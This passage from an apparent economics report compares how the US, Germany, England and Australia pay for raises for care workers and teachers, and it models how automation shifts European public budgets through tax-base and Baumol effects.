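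A one-off saving of 5% of staff time would cancel less than two years of the 3% annual growth in the cost of care in the earlier example. Cutting hours by 20% over 15 years would save about 1.5% a year, enough to offset half of that growth. Technology can slow the rise in the cost of care, but it would have to improve every year to stop it. The savings so far come mainly from paperwork and monitoring, which take up only part of the day. A robot that could safely lift, wash and dress people would save more staff time than any further improvement in note-taking.

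### Who keeps the gain

Where the government fixes the fee, the provider gets the saving from technology first, because its costs fall while its income stays the same. Many Japanese providers would use the money to cover losses. In *Towards the 2027 Revision of Care Fees*, Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (2026) says that about 40% of them run a deficit, because their fees have not kept up with prices and with pay rises of over 5% in other industries.

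The payer can take the saving back when it next sets the fees, in 2027. For now it is spending more. One current programme covers four-fifths of the cost of equipment with public money, and homes that prove their results can claim a bonus of about ¥1,000 a month per resident. For a home with 80 residents, that is less than a third of one care worker's monthly pay, even at 2017 wages. Only 4.7% of eligible services claimed this bonus in April 2026, while 36.2% claimed one that is a tenth as large but has easier conditions.

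Workers may gain through higher pay or easier work. Homes that take one of the equipment subsidies have to declare that they will pass any improvement in their finances on to staff as wages. In the 2017 data, robots did not clearly raise pay. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the 2026 study, that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses, and they thought this was consistent with a lighter workload.

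Aides who visit clients at home could lose out even if the tools work well. An American aide paid $17.21 an hour whose visits become 10% shorter earns 10% less, unless her agency raises her rate or finds her another client. If there were four vacancies per applicant, as in Japan, the agency would have plenty of clients to offer her. But travel between clients would use some of the time she saved, and not every agency pays for travel time.

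## How households, insurers and taxpayers pay for care

Technology has so far saved care employers too little to fund a large pay rise, so most of the money for one has to come from households, insurers and taxpayers. Countries divide that cost in very different ways. This section compares them by asking who would pay if a care worker earned one more dollar, euro or pound an hour.

Parents pay most of the cost of child care in the United States. In Germany, nursing home residents split the cost with a compulsory insurance fund. Medicaid and English councils buy care for people with little money, so their budgets largely determine whether the workers who provide that care get raises. In Australia, the federal government has recently paid for raises in aged care out of general taxes.

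A raise costs the employer more than the worker receives. American employers also pay 7.65% of wages towards the public pension and Medicare, so an extra dollar of pay costs them about $1.08.

### Parents' fees in American child care

If one worker looks after four toddlers, her raise adds 27 cents to the hourly cost of care for each child, or $605 a year for a child who attends 45 hours a week for 50 weeks. If she looks after ten four-year-olds instead, it adds $242 a year for each.

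*Child Care in America*, a yearly report from the advocacy group Child Care Aware of America, put the average price of a child care place at $13,184 in 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *The Economics of Child Care Supply in the United States* (2021) found that most for-profit centres make less than 1% profit, which at that price is under $132 per child. Such a centre cannot cover $605 per toddler from its profits, so it has to raise toddlers' fees by nearly 5%, assign more children to each worker or keep wages where they are.

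Raising fees is hard because the average price of child care already takes 10% of the median income of two-parent households and 33% of that of single parents, according to Child Care Aware of America's *Child Care Prices Rival Major Household Expenses* (2026). The Treasury explains that parents pay for child care early in their careers, when they earn least, and can rarely borrow against the higher pay they expect later. Many also compare the fee with what the mother would earn by working. Most estimates suggest that a 10% rise in price cuts mothers' employment by about 1%. Even this small effect matters to centres, because a month or two with empty places can wipe out their profit.

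Minimum wage increases show how child care centres respond when they have to raise pay. Brown and Herbst (2024) studied nearly 20 years of these increases in *Minimum Wage, Worker Quality, and Consumer Well-Being*, and in some tests compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. When the minimum wage rose by 10%, newly hired child care workers earned 1.0–1.3% more and the number of jobs did not change. Fees at centres in California rose by 4.2–8.1%, depending on the child's age. Centres also assigned 4.7% more children to each worker, and 12.2% fewer centres took children whose fees the government subsidises. More home-based carers took these children, so the total number with a subsidy fell by only 2.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

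The increase in fees seems too large to be explained by the increase in pay alone. Wages are about 70% of a centre's costs, so if every worker earned 1.3% more, costs would rise by less than 1%. Local minimum wages in California may have raised pay for many more of the staff, but fees may also have already been rising faster in the cities that adopted them. Brown and Herbst found similar price rises in national data, so parents probably paid for the raises, though perhaps less than these figures suggest.

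Parents got some benefit for the money. Fewer staff quit, and staff scored slightly higher on a standard measure of warmth and attentiveness towards children, even though each had more children to look after. Yet parents' online ratings of their centres fell a little, and more of their reviews complained about the price. *The Effect of the Minimum Wage on Childcare Establishments* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the number of providers held steady while larger centres gained ground.

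Public money can raise pay without raising fees, but the increase may not last once the money runs out. Congress gave child care providers $39 billion during the pandemic. Sadowski (2026) reports in *Child care pay still lags despite decades of policy change* that hourly pay rose in 2020 and 2021, then drifted back to about its earlier level after inflation. Child care workers earned about $20,000 a year less than the average woman in the early 1990s and $28,000 less in the early 2020s, in 2025 dollars. Over roughly the same period, the share of child care workers with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 20% to 32%.

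In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (2026), the federal agency in charge of child care subsidies, ended a rule that had limited what subsidised families pay to 7% of their income. For a family earning $40,000, the limit was $2,800 a year. States may keep the limit, but those short of money can now charge these families more.

A New Mexico law passed in February 2026 offers free child care to families of any income. The state can charge fees only in hard times, such as when inflation is high or oil revenue falls, according to Zaentz Navigator's *New Mexico Universal Child Care*. The state can draw up to $700 million over five years from a trust fund that oil revenue has increased from $300 million in 2020 to nearly $11 billion, the Albuquerque Journal reports. The rates it pays providers must reflect adequate wages, according to the New Mexico Early Childhood Education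 and Care Department's *Child Care Assistance Program Act* (2026). The state has also set aside $60 million for higher wages, according to the Hechinger Report, an education news site. That would fund a $1-an-hour raise for about 27,000 full-time workers for a year. Few other states have an oil fund to draw on, and if oil revenue fell, parents in New Mexico might have to pay again.

### Insurance contributions and residents' savings in Germany

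Germany's compulsory long-term care insurance covers only part of the cost of a nursing home. It pays a fixed monthly sum that depends on how much care the resident needs. The resident pays the remaining cost of care, board and lodging, and a share of the cost of the building. Since September 2022, homes have had to pay care staff at least the wages set by collective agreements in the sector.

Suppose a home has one full-time care worker for every two residents. If pay rises by €1 an hour, each worker costs about €200 more a month, including the employer's social contributions, which comes to €100 per resident. The fixed sum does not change, so the whole €100 is added to the residents' share of care costs. The fund then refunds a percentage of that share, and the percentage rises with the length of stay. A resident pays €85 of the €100 in her first year, €70 in her second, €50 in her third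 and €25 after that.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, the average monthly payment by residents of German care homes rose by €261 for those in their first year and by €128 for those who had stayed more than three years. These figures come from *Finanzielle Belastung einer/eines Pflegebedürftigen im Pflegeheim* (2026), published by the vdek, an association of six large health insurers.

vdek's *Eigenbeteiligungen steigen erneut* (2026) reports that care home residents in their first year were paying an average of €3,364 a month by July 2026. They paid €2,200 in the summer of 2022, just before the wage rule began, according to JournalMed's *Zuzahlungen für Pflege im Heim weiter gestiegen*. Payments rose by 53% in those four years. The care part of the bill accounted for three-quarters of the latest year's €256 increase.

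The vdek blames staff costs for the increase and says that care workers now earn more than the average across industries. Pappelbaum (2026) links those costs to the wage rule in *Eigenanteile in Pflegeheimen steigen weiter*, an article in the insurance trade press. Homes could also hire more staff under new national staffing standards from 2023, so some of the increase probably paid for extra workers. The insurers have an interest in how people explain the bills, because they want the state governments to pay for buildings and staff training, which would cut the average bill by €649 a month.

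When a resident's income and savings run out, social assistance pays, so local taxpayers then cover the care workers' raise. Spending on this assistance has risen in recent years, according to a paper from the Bundestag (2026), the federal parliament. Residents with modest savings are the most exposed, because they don't qualify for help at first and their savings soon run out.

A reform the government planned in mid-2026 would move more of the cost to residents. From 2027, new residents would wait longer for each increase in the refund. DAK-Gesundheit (2026), a large health insurer, calculated that average payments in January 2026 would have been €161 a month higher under the new rules. It also projects payments of more than €4,500 a month by 2035, over €330 more than under current law (DAK-Gesundheit, 2026). The health ministry also wants to end a monthly allowance of up to €131 for people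 with the mildest needs. Half the saving would go to preventive advice and half to the insurance fund, according to the Bundesgesundheitsministerium (2026).

### Care that governments buy for people with little money

Each American state sets the hourly rate its Medicaid programme pays for home care. At the $26 rate used earlier, of which the aide gets $17, an agency cannot fund a raise of $1.08 an hour by itself. If the state doesn't increase the rate, the agency either withholds the raise or loses money on every visit. If the state adds $1.08, the federal government pays at least half of it, and a larger share in poorer states.

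Raising the pay of all 4.3 million American aides by $1 an hour would cost about $7 billion a year, assuming each works around 1,500 hours, as their annual earnings suggest. Medicaid would pay a large part of that while its federal funding shrinks. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the budget law of July 2025 would cut federal spending on Medicaid by about $900 billion over ten years. Medicaid programmes must cover nursing homes, but most home care is optional. A state short of money can freeze its rates, approve fewer hours for each client or let its waiting lists grow. Frozen rates hold down aides' pay, while fewer approved hours reduce their work and leave clients and their relatives with less help.

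Until 2013, federal rules let agencies treat many home care workers as companions, who had no right to the minimum wage or overtime pay. A regulation that year extended both rights to about 2 million workers. In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed to repeal it and stopped enforcing it, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Bloomberg Law's *DOL Proposes Ending Health Aid Worker Wage, Overtime Protections* (2025) reports that the department argued the rule might discourage home care by making it more expensive.

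The overtime rule probably matters more than the minimum wage, since most aides earn far more than the federal minimum of $7.25. An aide who works 50 hours a week at $17.21 earns $947 with overtime pay and $861 without it, so repeal could cut her pay by $86 a week, or 9%. The agency or the state would keep the difference, which would pay for about three more hours of care at $26 an hour. Some states have their own overtime laws, which would still protect her. An agency might also avoid overtime by limiting aides to 40 hours, so some aides may now be working longer than they could before.

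The law was still unsettled in the spring of 2026. In April, a federal appeals court upheld a $15 million judgment against a home care firm and confirmed that the Department of Labor had the authority to issue the 2013 rule (Bloomberg Law, *DOL's $15 Million Victory in Home-Care Wage Case Survives Appeal*, 2026). In May, the department was still seeking to remove the protections (Sturgeon, *It Took Over 75 Years for Home Care Workers to Win Basic Rights*, PHI, 2026).

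English councils pay for the care of people with low incomes and few savings, and everyone else pays for their own. England has 1.5 million social care workers. The Resolution Foundation (2025), a think tank, reports that 21% of them have zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. About 7% of social care posts are vacant, compared with 2.5% across the whole economy, and 23% of social care workers left their jobs in 2024–25.

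The government wants to raise pay through a Fair Pay Agreement, which unions and employers will negotiate for the whole sector. It planned to set up the negotiating body by the end of 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two big milestones for millions of care workers in England* (2026). The Royal College of Nursing, a nurses' union, expects talks to begin in April 2027 and the first agreement to take effect in April 2028. Nobody has agreed any change in pay yet.

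The government has promised £500 million for the first year. If 1.5 million people work 30 hours a week, a raise of £1 an hour costs £2.3 billion a year, so £500 million would pay for a raise of 21 pence an hour, or less after employers' contributions. A critic quoted by The Independent put the raise at as little as 15 pence. The UK government says the money is part of an increase in adult social care funding, which will be more than £4 billion higher in 2028–29 than in 2025–26. Councils could spend more of that increase on wages, but they also need it to keep up with rising prices and a growing number of old people.

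The Department of Health and Social Care's *Fair pay agreement process in adult social care impact assessment* states that the £500 million goes to councils. A care home must pay the agreed wage to all its staff, whoever pays for its residents' care. If the council's fee rises by less than the home's costs, the home will probably try to make up the difference by charging more to residents who pay for themselves. Britain's competition regulator found in 2017 that these residents already paid about 41% more than councils did for places in the same homes.

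Homes with few such residents may have to spend less on care. Brown and Herbst cite research that found lower quality ratings at firms affected by an earlier British wage rise. They also cite research that found higher minimum wages led to fewer breaches of care standards and fewer deaths among residents in American nursing homes. The results might differ because of how easily homes could pass on the cost, though the countries and the measures of quality also differ.

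### Taxpayers in Australian aged care

Australia's Fair Work Commission, an independent tribunal, sets minimum pay for each occupation. From 2022 it ordered a series of pay increases for aged care workers because it decided that Australia undervalued their work. Most got 15% in 2023, and nurses have since gained about 12% more on average in three steps. In the last step, on 1 August 2026, the minimum for a first-year registered nurse rose from A$39.87 to A$41.36 an hour, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Aged Care Worker Wages* (2026). That increase is worth about A$2,900 a year to a full-time nurse.

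The federal government has committed A$17.7 billion to these increases, which cover 400,000 workers according to the Australian Treasury (2025). The nurses' three-step raise accounts for A$2.6 billion of this, as the Australian Department of Health's *Extra $2.6 billion to deliver another pay rise for aged care nurses* reports. The money also covers employers' extra costs on top of wages. Because the government matched its funding to the raise, a resident's bill does not have to rise when a nurse's pay does. In Germany, the insurer pays a fixed amount, so the resident pays for the increase.

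Residents of Australian care homes do not get all their care free. Since November 2025, new residents who can afford it have paid more towards their living costs and for help with tasks such as bathing. The government still pays for nursing in full.

Providers could keep some of the subsidy. A home that would have raised pay by 3% anyway could use the public funds for that raise and keep its own money. The health department tells providers to pass on the full subsidy and to pay for ordinary annual increases out of their own revenue. Providers must declare every quarter that they have done so, and the department publishes their answers and checks reported wages against the legal minimum. These checks can catch a provider that pays too little, but they cannot show what it would have paid without the subsidy, so some of the money may still fund raises that workers would have received anyway.

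### Schoolteachers

Taxpayers pay nearly the whole cost of schoolteaching in most rich countries. In the United States, governments employ about 1.2 million of the 1.4 million elementary teachers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Raising a teacher's pay by $1 an hour, or about $2,080 over a full year, would cost $83 per pupil in a class of 25. American governments spent about $12,800 on each child aged 5 to 18 in 2019, according to the Treasury report, so the raise would add less than 1%. They spent less than $500 on each child under three. Parents of toddlers therefore pay most of a raise for their child's carer, while parents of seven-year-olds pay the same towards a teacher's raise as childless neighbours with similar incomes.

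Secure public funding has not kept teachers' pay in line with that of other graduates. The Economic Policy Institute found that American public school teachers earned about 6% less a week than similar graduates in other jobs in 1996, and about 27% less in 2024. Better pensions and health insurance narrow the 2024 gap to about 17%. The institute has links to unions, and other economists dispute how to compare teachers with other graduates, but differences in method would not easily explain why the gap grew so much.

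A state can let teachers' pay decline for years before parents notice, because classrooms stay open. The earlier evidence on recruitment suggests that the effect may be weaker applicants. Parents notice changes in child care fees sooner, because they see the next month's fee. Yet the typical elementary teacher earns far more than the typical child care worker. Teachers need a degree, and far more of them belong to unions.

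### Unpaid care

If nobody funds the raise and an agency can't find staff at the old wage, relatives often do the work. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, estimated that 38 million people gave 36 billion hours of unpaid care to adults in 2021, worth about $600 billion at the wages of paid carers. Those hours equal more than 17 million full-time jobs, four times the number of paid aides. The estimate leaves out most care of healthy children. According to the Treasury, about 4 million people other than parents, mostly relatives and friends, looked after 8 million American children under 13 without pay in 2019.

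The dollar value of unpaid care depends on the price put on an hour. A relative might take longer over a task than a trained aide, and an hour at home while a father sleeps is not the same as an hour spent lifting him. Many carers also want to provide this care. The number of hours is therefore more useful than their dollar value, though it relies on carers' own reports.

Women do about three-quarters of all unpaid care worldwide, by the International Labour Organization's 2018 estimate, and some give up jobs to do it. In an American survey from 2018–19, parents of 2 million children under five said that problems with child care had made someone in the family quit a job, turn one down or greatly change one. The loss of earnings can last long after the child starts school. The Treasury report cites a study of American women with degrees which found that, 15 years after graduation, an 18-month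 break was associated with 41% lower earnings for women with business degrees and 15% lower earnings for doctors. The break probably did not cause the whole loss, since women who take breaks may differ in other ways from women who do not.

The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, estimates that subsidising child care for every eligible family below 150% of the poverty line would bring about 270,000 mothers into the labour force. The taxes they paid would recover part of the cost of the subsidy.

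Germany's long-term care insurance fund offers people who live at home a cash allowance in place of professional help, and most recipients use it to support family carers. The allowance is the fund's largest expense, at €21.0 billion a year, according to GKV-Spitzenverband's *Kennzahlen der sozialen Pflegeversicherung* (2026). The fund spent €6.9 billion on standard professional care visits and €4.8 billion on pension and other social insurance contributions for family carers. Families still pay for much of the help they buy. wir pflegen (2026), a group that represents family carers, reports that households using such services spend an average of €469 a month of their own money, though half spend €200 or less.

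Official statistics mostly miss unpaid care. Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, points out that measured growth in Britain and the United States rose in the 1970s and 1980s partly because married women moved from unpaid to paid work. Cuts to public care have the opposite effect. Suppose a state cuts a frail man's home care by ten hours a week, at $26 an hour. Its accounts show a saving of $13,520 a year. If his daughter earns the national median and works ten fewer hours a week to replace the aide, she loses $12,745 a year before tax, which no public account records.

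### Who gets care, and which households lose

| System | Who pays for the raise | What it means for workers | Who may go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| American child care | Parents, with some public subsidy | Median $16.82 an hour; pay limited by parents' budgets | Families who cannot afford the fee |
| German nursing homes | Residents first, then insurance and social assistance | Collectively agreed pay, now above the average by insurers' account | Few, but residents may use up their savings |
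| American Medicaid home care | State and federal taxpayers, if the state raises its rate | Median for all aides $17.21 an hour; overtime rights in doubt | Clients with unfilled hours or on waiting lists |
| English social care | Councils and people who pay for themselves | New pay deal due in 2028 | People in areas with many vacancies |
| Australian aged care | Federal taxpayers | At least A$41.36 an hour for a new registered nurse | Not clear from the wage rises |
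| American public schools | State, local and federal taxpayers | Falling behind other graduates | Almost nobody |

Workers do best where the payer has to meet a wage that someone else sets, as in Germany and Australia, and worst where the payer can refuse the raise. But a legal minimum for wages does not protect the people who need care, as German care bills show. For clients to keep their savings, someone else has to help pay those wages.

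A raise for care workers costs each household little if all households share it. About a million people work in American child care. Raising their pay by $1 an hour would cost roughly $2.2 billion a year if they all worked full time, or $17 for each of the country's 130 million households. If parents paid instead, the family of a toddler in full-time care would pay $605 a year. A couple without children would save $17, and single parents, whose fees already take a third of a typical income, would lose the most. Shared among all households, the $7 billion for aides would cost each about $54.

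Under public funding, well-paid people who never need care pay more than they get back. But nobody knows at forty whether they will spend four years in a nursing home, so many of them might reasonably accept the tax as insurance. In Germany, workers pay a fixed percentage of their wages, up to a ceiling, into the care fund, so a cleaner gives up a larger share of her pay than a highly paid engineer does. If the fund paid the full cost of a raise for care workers, cleaners and the care workers themselves would help to pay for it.

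When parents' fees fund child care, care workers with children in care can lose part of a raise to higher fees. A raise of $1 an hour gives a full-time American child care worker $2,080 more a year. If her centre passes the whole cost on to parents, and her own toddler has a full-time place without a subsidy, she pays $605 more a year in fees. After those fees and payroll tax, she keeps about $1,300 of the raise, before income tax and any cut in the public assistance that nearly half of these workers use.

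## What automation does to the public budgets that fund care

Taxpayers and compulsory insurance funds pay for nearly all schoolteaching and a large part of care. European governments and insurance funds collect more from a euro of wages than from a euro of profit. If automation moves income from wages to profits, revenue may grow more slowly than the economy just as rising pay makes care more expensive. Bastani and colleagues included both effects in one model of European public finances and found that the outcome depends less on the technology than on whether governments let public services grow with the economy.

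### The deficit, term by term

The model expresses everything as a share of value added, the income that production generates before consumption taxes. Leaving out interest on past debt,

deficit = E − tL × s − tK × (1 − s) − tC × (1 − E) − other

E is spending on public services, s is the labour share, and tL, tK and tC are the tax rates on labour income, capital income and private consumption. The consumption tax applies to 1 − E because households pay it on what they buy but receive public services free. "Other" is all remaining taxes minus all remaining spending, including pensions and other cash benefits. Bastani and colleagues hold it constant as a share of value added, an assumption that matters a great deal.

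Public services accounted for 18.3% of value added in the 27 countries of the European Union in 2023. They consist of public administration, defence, education, health and social work, so care and teaching are only part of the total. Wages made up 77.6% of value added in public services, compared with 46.1% in the rest of the economy, which Bastani and colleagues call the market sector, and 51.9% in the economy as a whole.

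Governments took 37.0% of labour income (including social contributions) and 19.6% each of capital income and private consumption. Out of every €100 of value added, they collected €19.20 from labour, €9.40 from capital and €16.00 from consumption. After spending €18.30 on public services, they had about €26.30 left for everything else. When €1 of income moves from workers to owners of capital, governments lose 37.0 cents and gain 19.6, a net loss of 17.4 cents.

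### From automated tasks to a wider deficit

In the model, machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. Automation increases the number of tasks machines can do, and at first a machine does a newly automated task for 20% less than a worker. Every task accounts for an equal share of a sector's costs, so when machines take over another 5% of the tasks, the sector's labour share falls by 5 percentage points.

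In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services. Bastani and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. For comparison, the labour share of companies worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012.

The main effect comes through the tax-base channel. Weighting each sector by its size, workers lose 0.817 × 5 + 0.183 × 2.5, or about 4.54 points of value added. Multiplying this loss by the tax gap of 0.174 gives 0.79 points of lost revenue.

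The other channel is Baumol's cost disease. Automation lowers costs in the market sector, and as firms compete for a fixed number of workers, wages rise by 2.8% across the economy. This makes public services 1.5% more expensive relative to other goods. Bastani and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between public services and private consumption at 0.67, based on estimates for 17 European countries, so households spend a slightly larger share on public services. This channel adds only 0.09 points to the deficit, so the tax base accounts for about nine-tenths of the total increase.

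The Baumol effect is small here because wages rise by only 2.8%. If the relative cost of public services doubled, as the cost of care did over 24 years in the earlier example, the same elasticity would raise their share of value added from 18.3% to about 22%. Over several decades of ordinary growth, the rising relative cost of public services could therefore add far more to government spending than it does in this one episode of automation.

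### Services that keep pace and services that stand still

The effect on the deficit depends on how many services governments then provide. Bastani and colleagues compare two extremes. Under demand-responsive provision, governments supply the quantity households would choose if they paid the cost themselves. Under fixed provision, the number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care stays the same. The table applies the model's rates to an economy that starts with €100 of value added.

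| Euros, at constant prices of private goods | Before | Services keep pace with demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 100.0 | 112.6 | 114.3 |
| Spending on public services | 18.3 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Tax on labour | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Tax on capital | 9.4 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Tax on consumption | 16.0 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Left for everything else | 26.3 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| The same, as a share of value added | 26.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |

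If services keep pace, the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added. Tax revenue rises from €44.60 to about €49.30. After paying for services, governments have €28.70 for pensions and other items, €2.40 more than before, but that spending would need €29.60 to grow as fast as the economy.

If governments freeze services, the deficit falls by 1.54 points. Some public service workers move to the market sector, so the economy grows slightly more, and the cost of the services rises by only 1.5%. Private consumption grows by 17%, but the amount of care provided does not increase.

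A freeze would be harsher in practice than in the model, which leaves out population ageing. If the number of frail people grows, the same total hours of care will mean fewer hours for each person. The European Commission projects that ageing alone will add 1.2 points of GDP to public spending between 2022 and 2070. The 0.87 points from automation, equal to about 0.79 points of GDP, would come on top of that.

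Governments are unlikely to choose either extreme. In the benchmark, they could expand services by 7.3% without widening the deficit, less than the 11.3% households would want.

### Why automating public services doesn't close the gap

Automating hospitals and schools faster can widen the deficit further. With services that keep pace, the deficit rises by 0.83 points if the market sector automates another 5% of its tasks and public services automate none, and by 0.92 points if public services also automate 5%.

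This happens because wages in the model depend on productivity in the market sector. Installing a machine in a hospital doesn't change anyone's pay, and the worker it displaces finds another job at the same wage, so total wages stay the same. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, who pay the lower tax rate. The economy also grows by 13.5% instead of 11.0%, which makes households want more services. Cheaper services save some money, but less than the tax base loses.

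Automating public services lets governments provide more care for the same money, so this result is not a case against it. With the deficit held constant, governments could expand services by 8.6% if they automated them as fast as the market sector, but by only 6.0% if they did not automate them at all. The deficit widens only because the model assumes that governments then provide even more. If provision is fixed, the deficit falls by 1.78 points with this automation and by 1.29 points without it.

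The result also depends on machines replacing workers. If AI made nurses and teachers more productive at tasks they kept, public services would become cheaper without moving income to capital, and the deficit would fall under either rule. The monitoring robots in Japanese nursing homes look more like this case, since they did not put carers out of work, though they also saved little money. Agrawal and Fox (2026) conclude in *The Smarter State?* that any saving from AI for American states and cities depends critically on labour-intensive services such as schools.

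### Why some countries lose more

With the benchmark automation and services that keep pace, the deficit rises in all 27 countries, by 1.43 points in Slovakia, 0.42 in the Netherlands and 0.41 in Luxembourg. Most of the difference comes from the gap between tax rates on labour and capital, which is 29 points in Slovakia and about 7 in the other two. The size of a country's public services matters much less. Germany has a gap of 17.5 points, and its deficit rises by 0.86, close to the average. France taxes capital more heavily than any other member state, and its deficit rises by 0.59.

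The exact ranking is less reliable than the link with the tax gap. National accounts don't separate a shopkeeper's pay for her own work from the return on her shop, and the benchmark counts both as capital income. When Bastani and colleagues instead treat two-thirds of self-employment income as wages, Greece drops from second place to twenty-third, because it has many self-employed people who pay little tax. The deficit still rises in every country.

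An insurance fund that depends on wages, as Germany's long-term care insurance largely does, would be more exposed than a whole government. In the benchmark, spending on public services grows by 13% and total wages by 2.8%. If a care fund's costs grew in line with that spending and its contributions in line with wages, it would have to raise its contribution rate by about a tenth, say from 4.0% of pay to 4.4%.

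### How much the assumptions matter

Several of the model's simplifications could change the size of the effect, and some could reverse it. The table shows the change in the deficit in percentage points of value added. Its last two rows combine the benchmark with cash benefits worth 17.6% of value added, their level in 2023.

| Assumption | Services keep pace | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | +0.87 | −1.54 |
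| Capital stock cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all new capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own all new capital and pay tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Cash benefits rise only with prices | −1.1 | −3.7 |
| Cash benefits rise only with wages | −0.7 | −3.3 |

The model has a single wage, so carers and teachers get the same 2.8% raise as market workers. Bastani and colleagues note that governments may be able to hold public pay down where they are the main employer. Freezing pay throughout public services would save about 0.4 points of value added, or a little over 0.2 points after subtracting the tax that governments would have collected on the raises. That would cover roughly a quarter of the wider deficit. But the evidence from nursing homes and Florida's schools suggests that a freeze would harm residents and pupils to some extent, through thinner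 staffing and weaker recruits.

**Unemployment.** Displaced workers in the model always find new jobs. If 1% of workers stayed unemployed, governments would lose labour taxes worth nearly 0.2% of value added and would also have to pay benefits. Bastani and colleagues accept that their results probably understate the pressure on budgets for this reason.

**The supply of capital.** In Bastani and colleagues' model, firms can rent any number of machines at a fixed world price, and the capital stock grows by 23%. This assumption fits one small country better than a whole continent automating at once. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) instead models a closed economy, in which AI raises the return on all kinds of capital. If the capital stock in Bastani and colleagues' model cannot grow at all, machines become more expensive, the saving on each automated task shrinks from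 20% to about 4%, and displaced workers push wages down by more than 9%. The deficit moves in the same directions as in the benchmark, but by less. Bastani and colleagues suggest reading this case as the short run. Care workers would be much worse off than in the benchmark, even though the public budget would look better.

The benchmark assumes that Europeans own all the machines. Many of the companies that build AI are American or Chinese, so some of the new income may go abroad. If foreigners owned all the added capital and paid tax only in their own countries, European governments would collect no capital tax on that income and no consumption tax when the owners spent it. The deficit would then rise by 2.9 points even if services were frozen. If governments could tax the income where firms use the machines, the rise would be 0.8 points or less. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy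 but Shrinks the Tax Base* makes the same point about profits booked abroad, and adds that gains that reach consumers as free or cheaper services also go untaxed. For a country without large AI companies, the rules on where profits are taxable could matter more than any change inside its hospitals.

The benchmark assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with prices, spending on them would fall by 2.0 points of value added, more than enough to cancel the wider deficit. The budget would then balance at the expense of pensioners, whose incomes would fall behind everyone else's. Many of them also pay part of their own care bills.

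The same choice appears in American projections. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) assume that AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point for 30 years. Official projections put federal debt at 175% of GDP by then, and the extra growth would cut that by 39 percentage points. Spending that grows more slowly than GDP accounts for 30 of those points, partly because Social Security pensions already in payment rise only with prices, while higher revenue accounts for only 2. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this as a continuation of current policy, because federal revenue and most kinds of spending have stayed roughly level relative to GDP for decades.

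World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* estimates that if all the extra income went to the richest fifth of Americans in the usual mix of wages and profits, the debt would fall by 49 points instead of 39, because that group pays a higher average tax rate. If all the extra income went to owners of capital, the budget would improve by less than if everyone shared the gains. Greater inequality among taxpayers can therefore help a budget with progressive taxes, while a shift from wages to profits hurts it.

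### Evidence from earlier automation

Some economists doubt that the tax base is in danger. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that works on technology policy, calculates that the American labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year for tax revenue to drop. Even then, growth would restore the lost revenue within another year. The labour share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

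The calculation is compatible with the European model, in which revenue also rises, but it addresses a different question. A government that pays for care needs revenue to grow as fast as the cost of the care people expect, and revenue can rise every year without keeping up.

Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2021), in *Automation and Taxation*, looked for the effect in tax records from 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016. Before 2008, countries that installed more robots collected less tax, but the loss came mainly from taxes on capital, which the tax-base channel does not explain. After 2008, they did not find an effect of robots or computers on total tax revenue. They conclude that the data do not show automation eroding tax revenue in the long run.

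That is reassuring about the past but only weak evidence against the model. The labour share has fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year in recent decades. At today's European tax gap, 21 years of that decline would reduce government revenue by 0.4 to 0.7 points of value added. Average tax revenue in these countries fell by more than that in the financial crisis alone, to 34.7% of GDP in 2009, so a slow loss of this size would be very hard to detect.

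### Can higher taxes leave everyone better off?

A larger deficit is a problem only if governments cannot or will not raise taxes. *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state* (Andersen and Kreiner, 2016) proves that under Baumol's assumptions a government can always keep its services without making any household worse off.

Suppose people earn €100 in total and pay €20 in tax for public services. Productivity then rises by 10% in goods production but not in services. Everyone's wage rises by 10%, so earnings reach €110 and the same services cost €22. If the government taxed away the whole raise, each person would take home what she did before for the same hours. She would have no reason to work more or less, and she would be as well off as before. The government would collect €30 and spend €22. It could give back the remaining €8, which would make everyone better off,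 or use some of it to expand services.

The surplus exists because productivity growth raises both earnings and the cost of services by 10%, and services are only part of the economy. If the government also provided 10% more services, their total cost would be €24.20. The tax rate would rise from 20% to 22%, but take-home pay would still increase from €80 to €85.80. Tax rates can therefore rise while everyone's living standards improve.

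The proof depends on two conditions that often fail. First, the tax system must be flexible enough to adjust payments at every level of income. Andersen and Kreiner concede that real tax systems may not be, and that people with the same income may value public services differently. Second, wages must rise in the same proportion for everyone. Andersen and Kreiner deliberately leave out technology that favours some workers over others, so their proof does not cover a man whose real wage has fallen since 1979, because he has no raise for the government to tax.

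Their model also has no capital. In the European benchmark, closing the budget gap would take about €1 for every €100 of initial value added, while workers as a group take home only €0.90 more than before. If governments raised the whole sum from wages, the tax rate on labour would rise from 37.0% to 38.8% and workers would lose their entire raise, although they would still have 11% more public services. Owners of capital gain nearly €9 after tax, and raising their rate from 19.6% to 21.3% instead would close the gap.

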